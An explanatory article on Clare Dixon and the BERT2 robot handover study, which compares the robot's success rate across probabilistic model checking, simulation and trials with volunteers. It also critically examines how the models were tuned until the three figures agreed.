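# Clare Dixon and the corroborative verification of human-robot teams: the BERT2 handover study

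## The robot, the handover task and Clare Dixon's part in the project

A robot that works beside people, on an assembly line or in a kitchen, will eventually have to hand somebody something. Its makers need evidence that it can do so safely and reliably, but each of the usual methods provides only part of it. Whether a handover goes well depends on the logic of the control program, on physical details such as how firmly the fingers grip, and on what the person does. A mathematical proof about the program leaves out the physical details, and while a trial with volunteers includes all three, nobody can run enough trials to cover every case.

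Engineers call gathering this evidence verification and validation, or V&V. Verification means checking that a system meets its stated requirements, and validation means checking that it is the system its users need. In *A corroborative approach to verification and validation of human–robot teams* (2019), Webster, Western and colleagues applied three V&V methods to a task in which BERT2, a humanoid robot at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, hands an object to a person. Where the methods disagreed, the team corrected the models the methods had used. They call this approach corroborative V&V. The computer scientist Clare Dixon is one of the paper's seven authors.

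### Dixon and the Trustworthy Robotic Assistants project

Dixon works on temporal logic and uses it to verify robots. Temporal logic adds operators such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic, so a requirement like "the robot eventually lets go" can be written as a formula that a computer can check. Dixon is a professor at the University of Manchester, where she leads the Autonomy and Verification group. According to her Manchester profile, she was at the University of Liverpool from 2001 to 2020, so the BERT2 work dates from her time there. Her own page also lists her as a member of the robotics committee of BSI, the British standards body.

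The study came out of Trustworthy Robotic Assistants, a £1.2 million project funded by the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a British public funder. The University of Liverpool announced the project in July 2013 in *Making robots more trustworthy*. According to Dixon's 2020 talk *Verifying Autonomous Robots*, the three main sites split the work: Liverpool did formal verification (mathematical analysis of a model of the robot), the Bristol Robotics Laboratory did simulation-based testing, and the University of Hertfordshire studied users. The project's website, RoboSafe, lists Michael Fisher as principal investigator at Liverpool and Dixon as co-investigator. Matt Webster, later the first author of the BERT2 paper, was their research associate.

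Dixon had already worked on the project's other robot, the Care-O-bot, a mobile home assistant that the University of Hertfordshire kept in a house full of sensors. She and her colleagues turned the 31 default behaviours behind its decisions into a model with 130,593 reachable states, and used a program to check the model's properties across all of those states. They found one small bug, a wrongly set flag, by reading through the behaviours rather than through the program's checks. Dixon notes that the model did not include a person.

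It is hard to say how much of the BERT2 study is Dixon's own work. *A corroborative approach to verification and validation of human–robot teams* (2019) does not state who did what, and the University of Manchester left the contribution field empty when it entered the paper in the 2021 national research assessment. It is safest to divide the work by site, crediting the model checking to the Liverpool authors (Webster, Dixon and Fisher) and the simulator and the trials with people to the Bristol authors (David Western, Dejanira Araiza-Illan, Kerstin Eder and Anthony Pipe). There is some direct support for the Bristol half of this division, because the recordings from simulations and experiments, *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human-Robot Teams* (Western, Araiza-Illan and colleagues, 2019), were released under those four names only.

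Dixon's affiliation differs between versions of the paper. *An Assurance-based Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (Webster, Western and colleagues, 2016), the first draft, lists her at Liverpool, as does the journal version. A later revision of the draft lists her at Bristol, which looks like a slip. None of the authors is from Hertfordshire, so the trials with BERT2 did not come from the group that specialised in user studies.

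### Three ways to check a robot

Model checking, Liverpool's method, starts from an abstract model of the robot and its surroundings, with a finite number of states and rules for moving between them. The engineer writes the requirement as a formula, and a program checks it against every possible run of the model. If the formula fails, the program prints a counterexample, the sequence of states that led to the violation. Probabilistic model checking adds probabilities to the rules and calculates the probability that the formula holds, which suits a robot whose sensors are sometimes wrong. The team used the probabilistic model checker PRISM for BERT2.

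The search is complete only for the model, so if the modeller left out the chance that the robot drops the object, the search will not find it. Dixon is open about her method's limits. She assumes a robot whose high-level decisions are separate from its low-level control, and she verifies the decisions but not the movement.

Simulation-based testing runs the robot's real control code repeatedly in a simulated world. The BERT2 tests used Gazebo, a simulator with a physics engine, and represented the person by a simplified head and hand. Each test controls the robot only indirectly, by varying what the simulated person does, and the control code responds. Small programs called assertion monitors watch each run and record whether it met a requirement, broke it or never tested it. A monitor checks a requirement only after some condition is met, such as the sensors reporting that the person is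 ready. If that condition never occurs, the run is no evidence either way. A simulator can include friction, inertia and the limits of the joints, which a model checker could hardly handle, but it only samples the possible runs.

In experiments, real people interact with the real robot, and observers check what happens against the written requirements. The observers have to make far fewer assumptions because the physics and human behaviour are real. But each run needs a volunteer and a laboratory, and safety and ethics rule out some of the situations researchers would most like to test.

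The plan to combine the methods predates any BERT2 result. Amirabdollahian, Dautenhahn, Dixon and colleagues argued in a two-page project paper from 2013, *Can You Trust Your Robotic Assistant?*, that no single technique can cover every safety aspect of a robot working with people. The BERT2 team therefore set out to demonstrate a view they already held.

### What to do when the methods disagree

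In Webster and colleagues' framework, every method needs a system model, which represents the robot and its surroundings, and a requirement model, which represents what the robot has to do. For model checking these are the state model and the formulas, for simulation the simulator and the assertion monitors, and for experiments the physical test rig and the requirements as written in English.

The framework ranks the methods by coverability, which is how much of its system model a method can examine, and by realism, which is how closely that model resembles the real system. There is generally a trade-off between the two. Model checking has the most coverability and the least realism, experiments have the least coverability and the most realism, and simulation is in between. Requirement models also involve a trade-off, between precision and breadth. A formula has an exact mathematical meaning,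 while English is vaguer but can express a wider range of requirements. For example, the requirement that users be satisfied can be written in English, but it is difficult to see how to write it in Python.

The translation from English is also a place where errors get in. One of the BERT2 requirements reads: "If the human is ready, the robot shall hand over the object." As a temporal formula it has the shape

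G (ready ⇒ F handed over)

where G stands for "always" and F for "eventually". So whenever the person is ready, the handover follows at some later point. The first assertion monitor for the same requirement went roughly like this: if the sensor readings are all good, wait for the robot's decision, then check that it released the object. But the English sentence is about the person, and the monitor starts from the sensors. A person can be ready while a sensor is wrong. Webster and colleagues point out another gap on the formal side, where "handed over" really means "released", even if the person then drops the thing.

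When two methods give different answers about the same requirement, the fault may lie in a system model that was built wrongly or does not match the real robot. It may also lie in a requirement model, as with the monitor just described, or in the tool, through numerical approximation or an unknown bug, though Webster and colleagues think this less likely with well-established software. The engineer compares the models, finds the cause, corrects it and runs the checks again.

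Part of this process is already automated. In counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, a program finds a violation in a rough model, checks whether it also occurs in a more detailed one, and refines the rough model if it does not. This works only for what an engineer can model formally, which excludes much of the interaction between a robot and a person. Webster and colleagues describe their approach as similar in spirit but more dependent on human judgement. That judgement matters a lot because the engineer decides which model to change when two disagree.

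The framework allows the methods to be used in any order. For BERT2, the team ran model checking and simulation first because trials with people cost the most. The two methods gave success rates (close to 100% and 80%) that differed enough for the team to start making corrections. The 2016 draft used the name "assurance-based verification" for this approach, where an assurance is the result that a method delivers. The journal version uses the terms "evidence" and "corroboration" instead, but the scheme is essentially the same.

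### The handover, step by step

BERT2 is a robot with only an upper body, and its builders designed it for research on how people and robots communicate, including through gaze and gesture. The handover of a table leg is part of a larger scenario in which the robot and a person assemble a table. Webster and colleagues chose a simple case so that they could explain all of it in one paper, but they also regard the handover as the most critical part of the shared task.

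The person begins by sending the robot an activation signal. BERT2 picks up the leg, holds it out and announces that it is ready to hand it over. The person answers aloud that they are ready to receive it. (In practice an operator passed on the person's spoken signals by pressing a key.) The person should then look at the leg and pull on it gently, while BERT2 makes three checks:

- Gaze: a motion-tracking system follows the position and angle of the person's head relative to the leg.
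- Pressure: the robot senses small changes in the position of its own fingers, a sign that the person is taking the weight.
- Location: the motion-tracking system shows whether the person's hand is on the leg.

BERT2 has a limited time to make the three checks, and the result of each is yes or no. If all three are yes, it should open its hand. Otherwise it should keep hold of the leg and end the handover. If the person loses interest or the robot runs out of time, the rest of the task is cancelled.

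The checks measure readiness only indirectly. The gaze check, for example, tracks the head, and a person can face the leg while looking elsewhere. The sensors also make mistakes. If they wrongly register a person as ready, the robot may let go of a leg that nobody is holding. A false negative, where they miss a person who is ready, is less dangerous: the handover fails because the robot keeps hold of the leg while the person tugs at it.

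### The requirements and the standards behind them

Webster and colleagues set BERT2 the following requirements, here in slightly plainer words:

- 1a. At least 95% of handover attempts succeed.
- 1b. At least 60% of handover attempts succeed.
- 2. If the person is not ready, the robot does not hand over the object.
- 3. If the person is ready, the robot hands over the object.
- 4. The robot always reaches a decision within a set time.
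- 5. The robot always does one of these: time out, decide to release the object, or decide not to release it.
- 6. The robot does not close its hand when the person is too close.
- 7. The robot starts at restricted speed.
- 8. When the robot is within 10 cm of the person, its hand moves at less than 250 mm per second.

The 95% figure is for a hypothetical factory, and the 60% figure is for a research laboratory that only wants to know whether the idea works most of the time. Both are based on the team's estimates of acceptable productivity, so a robot that meets requirement 1b has passed a fairly lenient test set by the team itself. Requirements 2 and 3 must be used together, because a robot that never let go of anything would meet requirement 2 but be useless. Engineers call requirement 2 a safety requirement (nothing bad happens) and requirement 3 a liveness requirement (something good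 eventually happens).

For requirements 2 to 8, the team drew on an earlier handover study and three international standards: ISO 10218 (2011) for industrial robots, ISO/TS 15066 (2016), which supplements it with rules for collaborative robots, and ISO 13482 (2014) for personal care robots. ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the new edition of Part 1 of ISO 10218, replaced the 2011 text in February 2025, and the revised series absorbs most of ISO/TS 15066. ISO also had a successor to ISO 13482 in final approval as of June 2026. The new ISO 10218 no longer uses the term "collaborative robot", on the grounds that only an application can be verified as collaborative. That fits the BERT2 study rather well, since it examines a robot and a person doing one particular job.

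Requirement 6 gives no distance for "too close" and requirement 4 gives no number of seconds for "a set time", so whoever applies a method has to decide what these phrases mean. The list also leaves out how the person feels. Dixon's definition of trustworthiness includes people perceiving a robot as safe, useful and reliable, and by that definition the nine requirements cover safety and function but not the rest of trustworthiness.

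The team chose to compare the success rate (requirements 1a and 1b) across the methods first. Many faults can lower it, including unforeseen ones, and a numerical result can reveal disagreements between the methods that a yes-or-no result would hide. They limited the comparison to the "typical use case", in which the person knows the robot, pays attention and is trying to complete the handover.

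## First results from model checking, simulation and trials with people

Webster and colleagues numbered their estimates of the handover success rate E1 to E5. The first three came from model checking (E1, 100.0%), simulation (E2, 80%) and trials with volunteers (E3, 88%). All three are for a cooperative person, so the differences come from the methods and their models.

### Model checking: E1

The team wrote the formal model of the handover by hand in about 300 lines of PRISM code. Webster, Dixon and Fisher are the only names on the 2018 release of the code, which suggests that the Liverpool authors did the model checking.

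The code has nine modules that run side by side. Four represent the person: one for the person's decisions and signals, and one each for gaze, hand pressure and hand location. Another four represent BERT2, with one module for the robot's decisions and one for each of its three sensors. The ninth keeps time. Each module has some variables and a set of transition rules, and a rule can change a variable only when its precondition holds. In words, the main rule for the gaze sensor is:

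*If the robot is waiting for sensor readings and the person is looking at the leg, the gaze reading becomes "okay" with probability 0.95 and "not okay" with probability 0.05.*

Under the rules in the robot's module, the robot releases the leg if all three readings are okay and otherwise stays in the waiting state. Most steps also add to the clock. Webster and colleagues allow 10 seconds for moving the hand to the leg, 5 seconds for grasping it and a tenth of a second for each sensor reading.

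The person in this model never loses interest, and their gaze, pressure and location are always right. Webster and colleagues could have chosen other values, for example to represent somebody tired, but they wanted to look at the robot's reliability on its own. The 95% for the sensors was a guess. They had no measurements or hardware specifications, so they assumed that the sensors would be right "most of the time". They also gave each sensor a 5% chance of a false positive, registering an unready person as ready, but this has no effect when the person is always ready.

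To check requirement 1a, the team wrote it as a formula:

P ≥ 0.95 [ F handover successful ]

The part in brackets is true of a run if the handover succeeds at some point during it, and P is the probability that this happens. *The P operator*, a page of PRISM's manual, explains that a formula with a bound such as "≥ 0.95" returns a yes or a no, while one with "=?" in place of the bound returns the probability itself. F sets no deadline, and although PRISM has a version of it with a time limit, here the limit is in the model, where the robot gives up after 100 seconds.

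The probability was 0.9999948, or about five failures in a million handovers. On this evidence, BERT2 easily meets both the 95% and the 60% requirement. A laptop took only 37 seconds to build the model, which had 42,960 states and 236,643 transitions, and a fifth of a second to check the formula.

The success rate is so high because the modelled robot can keep re-reading its sensors. If it had only one attempt, all three sensors would have to be right at once, with a probability of 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 86%. If the robot can try again after a bad set of readings, the probability rises to about 98% with two attempts and 99.7% with three. These figures are a simplification, since the sensors in the PRISM model update one at a time. With an ideal person and no other source of failure, the handover can fail only if the bad readings last until the robot times out.

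This differs slightly from the task that Webster and colleagues describe, in which BERT2 ends the handover if a check fails. E1 therefore depends much more on the decision to let the robot read again than on the guess of 95%. PRISM calculated accurately, but its inputs were rough, so the long string of nines is not a sign of precision. Webster and colleagues make the same point about their sensor figures.

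The model also leaves out most of the ways a physical handover can go wrong. Its rule for grasping has only one outcome, a leg in the robot's hand. Pressure is either okay or not okay, so the model cannot represent a person pulling slightly too gently. The model describes what the control code is supposed to do and does not include the code itself, so it could not have shown a software crash that later turned up in simulation. Dropping a table leg is a failure of movement, which Dixon leaves outside her verification.

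### Simulation: E2

BERT2's control program uses ROS, the Robot Operating System, an open-source framework for robot software. The Gazebo simulator works with ROS, so the team could run the same code in simulation and on the robot. For the simulation, they had to build simulated sensors, simulated joint controllers and a physical description of the robot. Araiza-Illan, Western and colleagues (2015) describe an earlier version of this set-up in *Systematic and Realistic Testing in Simulation of Control Code for Robots*. The handover program in that version had only 212 statements of Python. The paper is from the Bristol side of the project, and Dixon is not an author.

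A test here is a script for the simulated person. The test generator first outlines a sequence of actions, such as activating the robot, waiting for its announcement, signalling readiness and looking at the object. It then draws random values from set ranges for details such as how long a signal lasts and exactly where the person's head is. In the BERT2 study, these details also included the robot's starting pose and the force of the person's pull.

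The outline can come from random choices or from a model. For the model-based tests, the Bristol group used UPPAAL, another model checker. They gave it a model of the robot and the person and had it search for a run with a particular feature, such as one where all three sensor readings are good and the robot lets go. Removing the robot's actions from that run leaves a script for the person.

Araiza-Illan and colleagues first ran 100 simulated tests with random outlines. Only 30 got as far as checking the robot's decision, and none had all three sensor readings correct. They then ran another 100 in which the person always activated the robot. This time 94 reached a decision, but again none had three correct readings, because a person who acts at random hardly ever gets through the whole protocol in the right order. The 200 runs therefore never tested the requirement "if the sensors are all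 correct, release the object", although handing over objects was the robot's purpose. Of four model-based tests, two had three correct readings, and the robot released the object in both.

Assertion monitors then check each run, and they can use information that would be hard to get from a real robot. For instance, whenever the control code closes the robot's hand, Araiza-Illan and colleagues' monitor reads the position of the centre of the simulated person's hand. The run fails if that point is less than 5 cm away, which they defined as "too close".

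The most useful discovery in the BERT2 simulations came from watching preliminary runs, not from a monitor. Webster and colleagues saw that the robot sometimes dropped the object while grasping or carrying it, a possibility nobody had considered. The existing monitor for the success rate was unlikely to catch this, because it began its check only once the sensors reported that the person was ready. After a drop, that would probably never happen, so the run would be left out of the success rate instead of counting as a failure, and the rate could stay high even if the robot dropped half of the table legs.

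The team therefore rewrote the monitor so that its check began when the robot grasped the object. To pass, a run now had to meet these conditions in order:

- The object stays in contact with the robot's hand until the sensing is finished.
- The sensors all report that the person is ready.
- The robot reaches a decision and releases the object.

Besides detecting dropped objects, the change made good sensor readings part of what the robot had to achieve. Previously, they had been a condition for starting the check. A handover that failed because of a sensor error would now count as a failure, which is surely how a factory manager would understand "success rate".

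With the new monitor, 80 of 100 simulated handovers succeeded. BERT2 now passed the 60% requirement but failed the 95% one, which it had passed according to PRISM. The results disagreed mainly because the formal model implied that the robot never dropped anything, while in the simulator it dropped the object 20% of the time.

It was less clear which of the two was closer to the truth. The simulator could represent a dropped object, but how often this happened depended on quantities such as friction and inertia, some of which were still set to default or placeholder values. The simulated person also pulled with a force of at least 5 newtons, roughly the weight of half a kilogram, so the simulation, like the PRISM model, left out weak pulls. Running more simulations would have narrowed the statistical error on the 80% but corrected neither problem. More runs were certainly possible, since 100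 take around two hours on one computer, at about 69 seconds each.

### Grip trials and volunteers: E3

To find out how often the grip failed, the team had the real BERT2 pick up and carry the object 100 times with nobody there to receive it. It dropped the object three times. The simulator's drop rate of 20% was clearly much too high, and the PRISM model's 0% was slightly too low. These trials needed no volunteers, so they were an easy way to check the most doubtful number before the trials with people. Both methods had put the handover success rate above 60%, and the simulator's figure now looked too pessimistic, so the team went ahead with people.

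The team recruited ten adults from the Bristol Robotics Laboratory and the local area. Four were postdoctoral roboticists, three were postgraduate robotics students, one was a robotics entrepreneur and two had no experience of robots. Each volunteer received clear instructions and practised until they had completed three handovers in a row. They then did ten more that counted towards the results, and were told to try to make every one succeed. The robot started each handover in a random pose. The leg was always in the same place but turned at a random angle, which could affect both the motion tracking and where the person put their hand.

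Of the 100 handovers, 88 succeeded. The team went through the videos and the sensor logs to find the cause of each failure:

| Volunteer | Robotics experience | Practice runs | Successes out of 10 | Causes of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Entrepreneur | 5 | 9 | Pressure |
| 2 | Postdoctoral | 4 | 10 | |
| 3 | Postgraduate | 6 | 8 | Pressure, location |
| 4 | None | 6 | 7 | Grip, pressure (twice) |
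| 5 | None | 6 | 9 | Grip |
| 6 | Postdoctoral | 3 | 10 | |
| 7 | Postgraduate | 3 | 10 | |
| 8 | Postdoctoral | 6 | 6 | Pressure (twice), location (twice) |
| 9 | Postdoctoral | 3 | 9 | Pressure |
| 10 | Postgraduate | 6 | 10 | |

The "pressure" and "location" failures in the table are false negatives. In seven handovers the volunteer was visibly pulling on the leg but the reading stayed below the robot's threshold, and in three the volunteer's hand was on the leg but the robot did not register it. In the other two failures the robot dropped the leg, a grip failure rate of 2 in 100. The team calculated the sensor failure rates, 7.1% for pressure and 3.1% for location, from the 98 handovers in which the robot kept its grip.

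The gaze check never failed and the robot never timed out. Webster and colleagues note that such failures are rare, not impossible. Zero failures in 98 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. They could not measure false positives, because every volunteer was ready every time. As far as an observer could tell, the ideal person in the PRISM model was therefore a fair description of these volunteers.

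The success rate was 80% in simulation and 88% with the volunteers, a difference that chance could explain in two samples of 100. But all 20 failures in simulation were drops, while the real robot had two drops and ten sensor errors. Anybody who compared only the totals might have concluded that the simulator was roughly right, because its extra drops partly offset its lack of sensor errors.

The volunteers' result applies to a narrow group of people. Seven of the ten needed more than three practice runs, so they must have failed at least once during practice, and the 12% doesn't include those failures. Webster and colleagues acknowledge that such an experiment estimates the success rate within a set of constraints, not the overall rate. A new worker on a first shift, or somebody talking to a colleague while reaching for the leg, is outside those constraints.

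The trial had only ten volunteers. The team wanted to treat the 100 handovers as independent samples from a single distribution, so they tested whether experience or learning made a difference. A Kruskal–Wallis test, which ranks all the scores and compares the ranks between groups, found no significant effect of experience on the number of successes (p = 0.682) or practice runs (p = 0.412). They also tested whether the number of "human-related" failures changed over each volunteer's ten handovers. The correlation with the handover's position in the sequence was weak and not significant (Spearman's ρ = 0.220, p = 0.541). "Human-related" presumably covers everything except dropped legs, and is a slightly odd label for failures that the team otherwise classed as sensor errors.

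These tests are poor evidence that experience and practice make no difference. The four experience groups had one, two, three and four members. With ten data points, a Spearman correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so the test would have detected only a strong learning effect. The raw numbers are not evidence of a large effect of experience either. The two novices succeeded in 80% of their handovers and the other eight volunteers in 90%, but both dropped legs were in the novices' handovers, and without those two their rate is 89%. Webster and colleagues accept that a larger group might reveal weak effects, and they regard ten people as enough to demonstrate their method. That seems reasonable, but the small sample limits how far the overall success rate of 88% can be relied on.

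Neither test checks whether individuals differ from one another regardless of experience. Volunteer 8, a postdoctoral roboticist, had four of the twelve failures, while four people had none. A chi-squared test on the ten scores gives a borderline p-value of about 0.05, and the test is only approximate with counts this small. If people do differ, ten handovers by one person provide less information than one handover by each of ten people.

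Webster and colleagues give no margin of error for the 88%, though they mention the modified Wald method as a way to calculate one in future work. For 88 successes in 100 independent trials, that method gives a 95% confidence interval of about 80% to 93%. A rough interval based on the ten individual scores is wider, at about 78% to 98%. Both intervals are well above 60%, but the wider one includes 95%, so the volunteers' results alone don't rule out that BERT2 also meets the 95% requirement.

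## How the models were revised until the three figures agreed

The team now had three success rates for one task: 100% from model checking, 80% from simulation and 88% from the trials with volunteers. Any of the three could have been wrong, but Webster and colleagues kept the trial result (E3) as it was. They took the failure rates they had measured for the grip and the sensors as the best estimates available, and changed first the simulator and then the PRISM model to match. These changes brought the other two success rates closer to 88%.

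### Tuning the simulator: E4

The simulated robot had dropped legs too often, and its sensors had made too few errors. To reduce the drops, the team replaced default and placeholder values with more realistic estimates of inertia, material properties and the joints' torque and speed limits. The drop rate fell from 20% to 1.6%.

Recordings of the trials showed that the location errors came from the motion-tracking system, which would briefly lose the table leg and place it somewhere else. Because the robot measures the position of the hand relative to the leg, the hand then seemed to be in the wrong place. The team reproduced this fault in the simulation by making the tracker move the leg to an arbitrary point in 3.1% of readings, while leaving the person's head and hand where they were.

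In all seven pressure failures, the volunteer had pulled more gently than people did in the other handovers. The team could not recover the exact forces from the recordings, so they lowered the minimum pull in the simulation by trial and error, from 5 newtons to 1 newton (about the weight of 100 grams), until its failure rate was close to the measured one.

They then ran 500 simulations in which the person always followed the protocol. The robot succeeded in 439 of them, a rate of 87.8% (E4).

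| Outcome | Volunteers | Tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Successful handover | 88 of 100 (88.0%) | 439 of 500 (87.8%) |
| Grip failure | 2 of 100 (2.0%) | 8 of 499 (1.6%) |
| Pressure false negative | 7 of 98 (7.1%) | 32 of 491 (6.5%) |
| Location false negative | 3 of 98 (3.1%) | 21 of 491 (4.2%) |
| Gaze false negative | 0 of 98 | 0 of 491 |
| Software crash | 0 of 100 | 1 of 500 (0.2%) |

Webster and colleagues concede that the match between the totals "slightly overestimates the true accuracy of the simulator", because the rates for individual failures differ more than the totals do. The tuned simulator produces too many location errors and too few drops and pressure errors. These differences partly cancel in the total, as larger ones did before the tuning. The remaining gaps are small, and with counts this low, chance could explain all of them.

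Some of these matches are better evidence for the simulator than others. The team put the location errors in by hand at the measured rate, so a rough match was expected. For pressure, they adjusted one number until the failure rate matched, and many other patterns of pulling would have produced the same 7%. The drop rate is stronger evidence because it fell once the team made the physics more realistic. But they were aiming for the measured rate there too, and they do not report how many values they tried.

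### A crash that the trials had missed

In one of the 500 runs, the monitor for the success rate returned no result. The logs showed that the robot's control code had crashed. It had tried to connect to the module that plans the arm's movements, but the connection timed out, and the high-level code did not handle that error. Nobody had considered this failure, and it never happened with the volunteers.

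The trials were probably too small to reveal it. If the crash really occurs once in 500 handovers, a set of 100 handovers will miss it about 82% of the time. Webster and colleagues accept that it may never happen on the real robot, for example because running a simulation puts a different load on the computer. But further trials could not rule it out completely, so they took the cautious option and adopted the simulated rate of 0.2%. (The crash also broke requirements 4 and 5, on reaching a decision.)

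A single event in 500 gives only a rough estimate of the rate, with a 95% confidence interval from nearly zero to about 1.1%. Finding the fault matters more than knowing how often it occurs, because a programmer can add the missing error handling whatever the rate is.

### Revising the PRISM model: E5

The team changed the PRISM model in four steps and checked the success rate after each one. Every row of this table includes the changes in the rows above it:

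| Version of the model | Probability of success | States |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with guessed sensor rates (E1) | 0.9999948 | 42,960 |
| Measured sensor rates | 0.9999954 | 31,120 |
| One reading per sensor per handover | 0.9001458 | 15,614 |
| 2% grip failure | 0.8821429 | 15,615 |
| 0.2% software crash (E5) | 0.8803786 | 15,623 |

The researchers first replaced the guess of 95% reliability with the rates from the trials. This had almost no effect, because the model still wrongly let the robot keep re-reading its sensors.

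The team also cut the false-positive rate from a guessed 5% to zero because the trials had produced no false positives. The volunteers were always ready, however, so the trials could not have produced any. The change does not affect E5, but it would matter for any question about a person who is not ready.

The model applied the sensor failure rates to every reading, although they had been measured per handover. The 7.1% for pressure means that the sensor failed in 7 of 98 handovers, and a handover in the model could include many readings. The team fixed this by adding a flag to each sensor's module. The flag starts as false and becomes true permanently when the sensor takes its reading, so there is no second reading. After a bad reading, the robot now waits until it runs out of time. The success rate fell from nearly 100% to 90.0%.

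The old version also seems unrealistic for a reason that Webster and colleagues do not give. It treated each sensor reading as independent of the last. Somebody who pulls too gently will probably still be pulling too gently a tenth of a second later, so reading the sensor again helps much less in reality than in the model.

This revision shows the value of comparing methods better than any of the others. PRISM's calculation was correct, and nothing in its output pointed to a mistake. The team found the mismatch by comparing PRISM's result with a figure from the real robot. The simulator may have a slight version of the same problem, since the team also applied the per-handover rate of 3.1% to individual readings there. That could explain why its location errors were slightly high, at 4.2%, although chance is an equally good explanation.

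The revised model reproduces how often sensing fails over a whole handover, but it no longer represents how the readings follow one another. One of the team's suggestions for improving BERT2 is "debouncing", which means ignoring brief flickers in a sensor's output. To estimate how much that would help, an engineer would have to put repeated readings back into the model, along with measurements of how errors persist from one reading to the next.

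The last two steps added failures that the original model had left out. For the grip, the team used the 2% failure rate from the trials with volunteers rather than the 3% from the 100 earlier trials of the grip alone. They placed the failure at the moment of release, although the real robot dropped the leg while grasping or carrying it, but this does not affect the success rate. Finally, they added the 0.2% chance of a crash at the start of the task, which gave E5, 88.0%. With a 3% grip failure rate, E5 would have been 87.1%, and with the two sets of trials pooled (5 drops in 200), it would have been 87.6%.

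For this one requirement, the whole model now reduces to a short multiplication:

(91/98) × (95/98) × 0.98 × 0.998 = 0.8804

The factors are the probabilities that the pressure sensor works, the location sensor works, the grip holds and the software does not crash. A reader can reproduce E5 from these with a calculator, without using PRISM. The calculation does not need the model's 15,623 states or its clock, though they may be useful for other requirements.

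The multiplication also explains why E5 is so close to the 88% from the trials, since three of its four factors come from those trials. Every failed handover in the trials had exactly one cause, so 100 handovers minus 2 drops, 7 pressure errors and 3 location errors leaves 88. PRISM treats the two sensors as independent, so both can fail in the same handover. This makes failed handovers slightly rarer, and the model gives 88.2% before the crash is included. The crash, which never happened in the trials, lowers the result by almost exactly the extra 0.2 points. The match to the nearest tenth of a percentage point is therefore a coincidence, although the two figures were almost certain to be within a point or so of each other.

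### What the agreement is worth

The team tested the models on the data they had used to build them. They fitted the simulator to the 100 handovers with volunteers, and the PRISM model to the same handovers plus one number from the simulator. They then compared all three figures, and ran no new trials afterwards. E4 and E5 are therefore not independent estimates of BERT2's success rate, so the agreement of the three figures near 88% is weaker evidence than agreement between three independent estimates would be.

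Webster and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments alone would have given a similar success rate, but they reply that agreement with an abstract model gives confidence that the model is a correct interpretation of the task. This claim about the model is easier to defend than one about the 88%. If the list of failures had been incomplete, or if one kind of failure had made another much more likely, the total could have been wrong even with every individual rate correct. In the version with repeated readings, it was wrong by 12 percentage points. The match therefore does check the models' structure and how they combine the failure rates, but it is a much weaker test of whether they can predict anything new.

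The order of the work is another reason for caution. After the third version of the model gave 90.0%, Webster and colleagues called the gap from 88% noticeable and kept looking for causes. A two-point gap is well within the sampling error of 100 trials, so it was no reason to continue. They were still right to add the grip failure, because they had seen the robot drop the leg. In the 2016 draft, they report that after reaching 88.0% they compared the model with the experiment and the simulator once more and found nothing else to improve. An engineer who looks for errors mainly when the totals disagree is likely to miss errors that cancel out. The team's comparison of individual failure rates guards against this better than comparing totals does.

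A fairer test would hold some of the data back. The published scores are detailed enough to try this roughly, although the paper does not. Volunteers 1 to 5 had two drops in 50 handovers, and in the remaining 48 they had four pressure errors and one location error. Multiplying the success rates gives

(48/50) × (44/48) × (47/48) = 0.862

so a model fitted to those five people predicts a success rate of about 86% for the others. Volunteers 6 to 10 in fact succeeded in 45 of 50 handovers, or 90%. That is a pass, but an easy one, because with only 50 handovers any prediction between about 78% and 96% would have been compatible with the result. The robot also dropped nothing in the second group, where the model would have expected two drops.

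New trials under changed conditions would have been more informative still. The team could, for instance, have lowered the pressure sensor's threshold, used the simulator to predict the new success rate, and then invited the volunteers back. The minimum pull of 1 newton would have mattered then, because the benefit of a lower threshold depends on how gently people really pull.

### The margin of error

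Webster and colleagues report the average of the three final figures as 87.9% ± 0.1%. The ±0.1% measures how far apart the three estimates are, which was bound to be small because the team had adjusted two of them to match the third. It does not include the sampling error in BERT2's measured success rate, which is far larger. Even the narrower of the two 95% intervals calculated earlier for the trials runs from about 80% to 93%.

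More simulation does not solve the problem, because it only gives a more precise estimate of the simulator's success rate, not the robot's. For 439 successes in 500 runs, the modified Wald method gives an interval of about 85% to 90%, and 50,000 runs would make it very narrow. Webster and colleagues note in their plans for future work that such intervals do not describe the accuracy of the models.

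The uncertainty in the trials also affects E5. Seven pressure errors in 98 handovers are compatible with a true error rate of about 3% to 14%. Varying only that rate in the multiplication moves E5 between about 92% and 81%, before allowing for any uncertainty about the grip or the location sensor.

Researchers have since developed ways to include this kind of uncertainty in the calculation. In *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018), Zhao, Robu and colleagues, including Fisher and Webster from the BERT2 study, use Bayesian methods to learn a model's unknown probabilities from operational data. These methods start from a prior belief and update it as data come in. One of their two estimators uses a set of prior beliefs, so the result does not depend on a single choice. They demonstrated the approach on data from unmanned underwater vehicles. *Bayesian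 Learning for the Robust Verification of Autonomous Robots* (2023) develops a similar remedy, on the grounds that current methods based on probabilistic model checking do not handle uncertain parameters well. Applied to BERT2, either approach should give a range for E5 instead of a single value with ten decimal places.

*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) presents SureSim, a method that combines real trials with many more simulated ones. It relies on a statistical technique called prediction-powered inference. Roughly, the researcher runs some trials both in reality and in a matching simulation, measures the simulator's average error, and uses it to correct the average of many further simulated runs. The resulting confidence interval accounts for the simulator's errors. The BERT2 data would not easily fit this method. The method needs a simulated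 twin for each real handover, and the team could not recover how hard each volunteer had pulled.

The team concluded that BERT2 meets requirement 1b, a success rate of at least 60%, but not requirement 1a, at least 95%. The trials alone support both conclusions, but the first more strongly. With 88 successes in 100 handovers, a true rate below 60% is almost impossible. If the true rate were 95% and the handovers were independent, the chance of 88 or fewer successes would be about 0.4%. Treating each volunteer's score as one data point raises that chance to about 7%. So BERT2 probably misses the 95% factory target, and E4 and E5 do not strengthen that conclusion.

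## Does the study show that no single method is enough?

For the success rate, the trials with volunteers supported the same conclusions as all three methods together. Webster and colleagues also make a broader claim, that no single technique can in practice cover a whole system of robot and person. They argue from three premises:

- A method that examines every case, such as model checking, needs a simplified model.
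- A method that keeps the physical detail, such as simulation or a trial, only samples the cases.
- Any model may be wrong, and so may any translation of a requirement.

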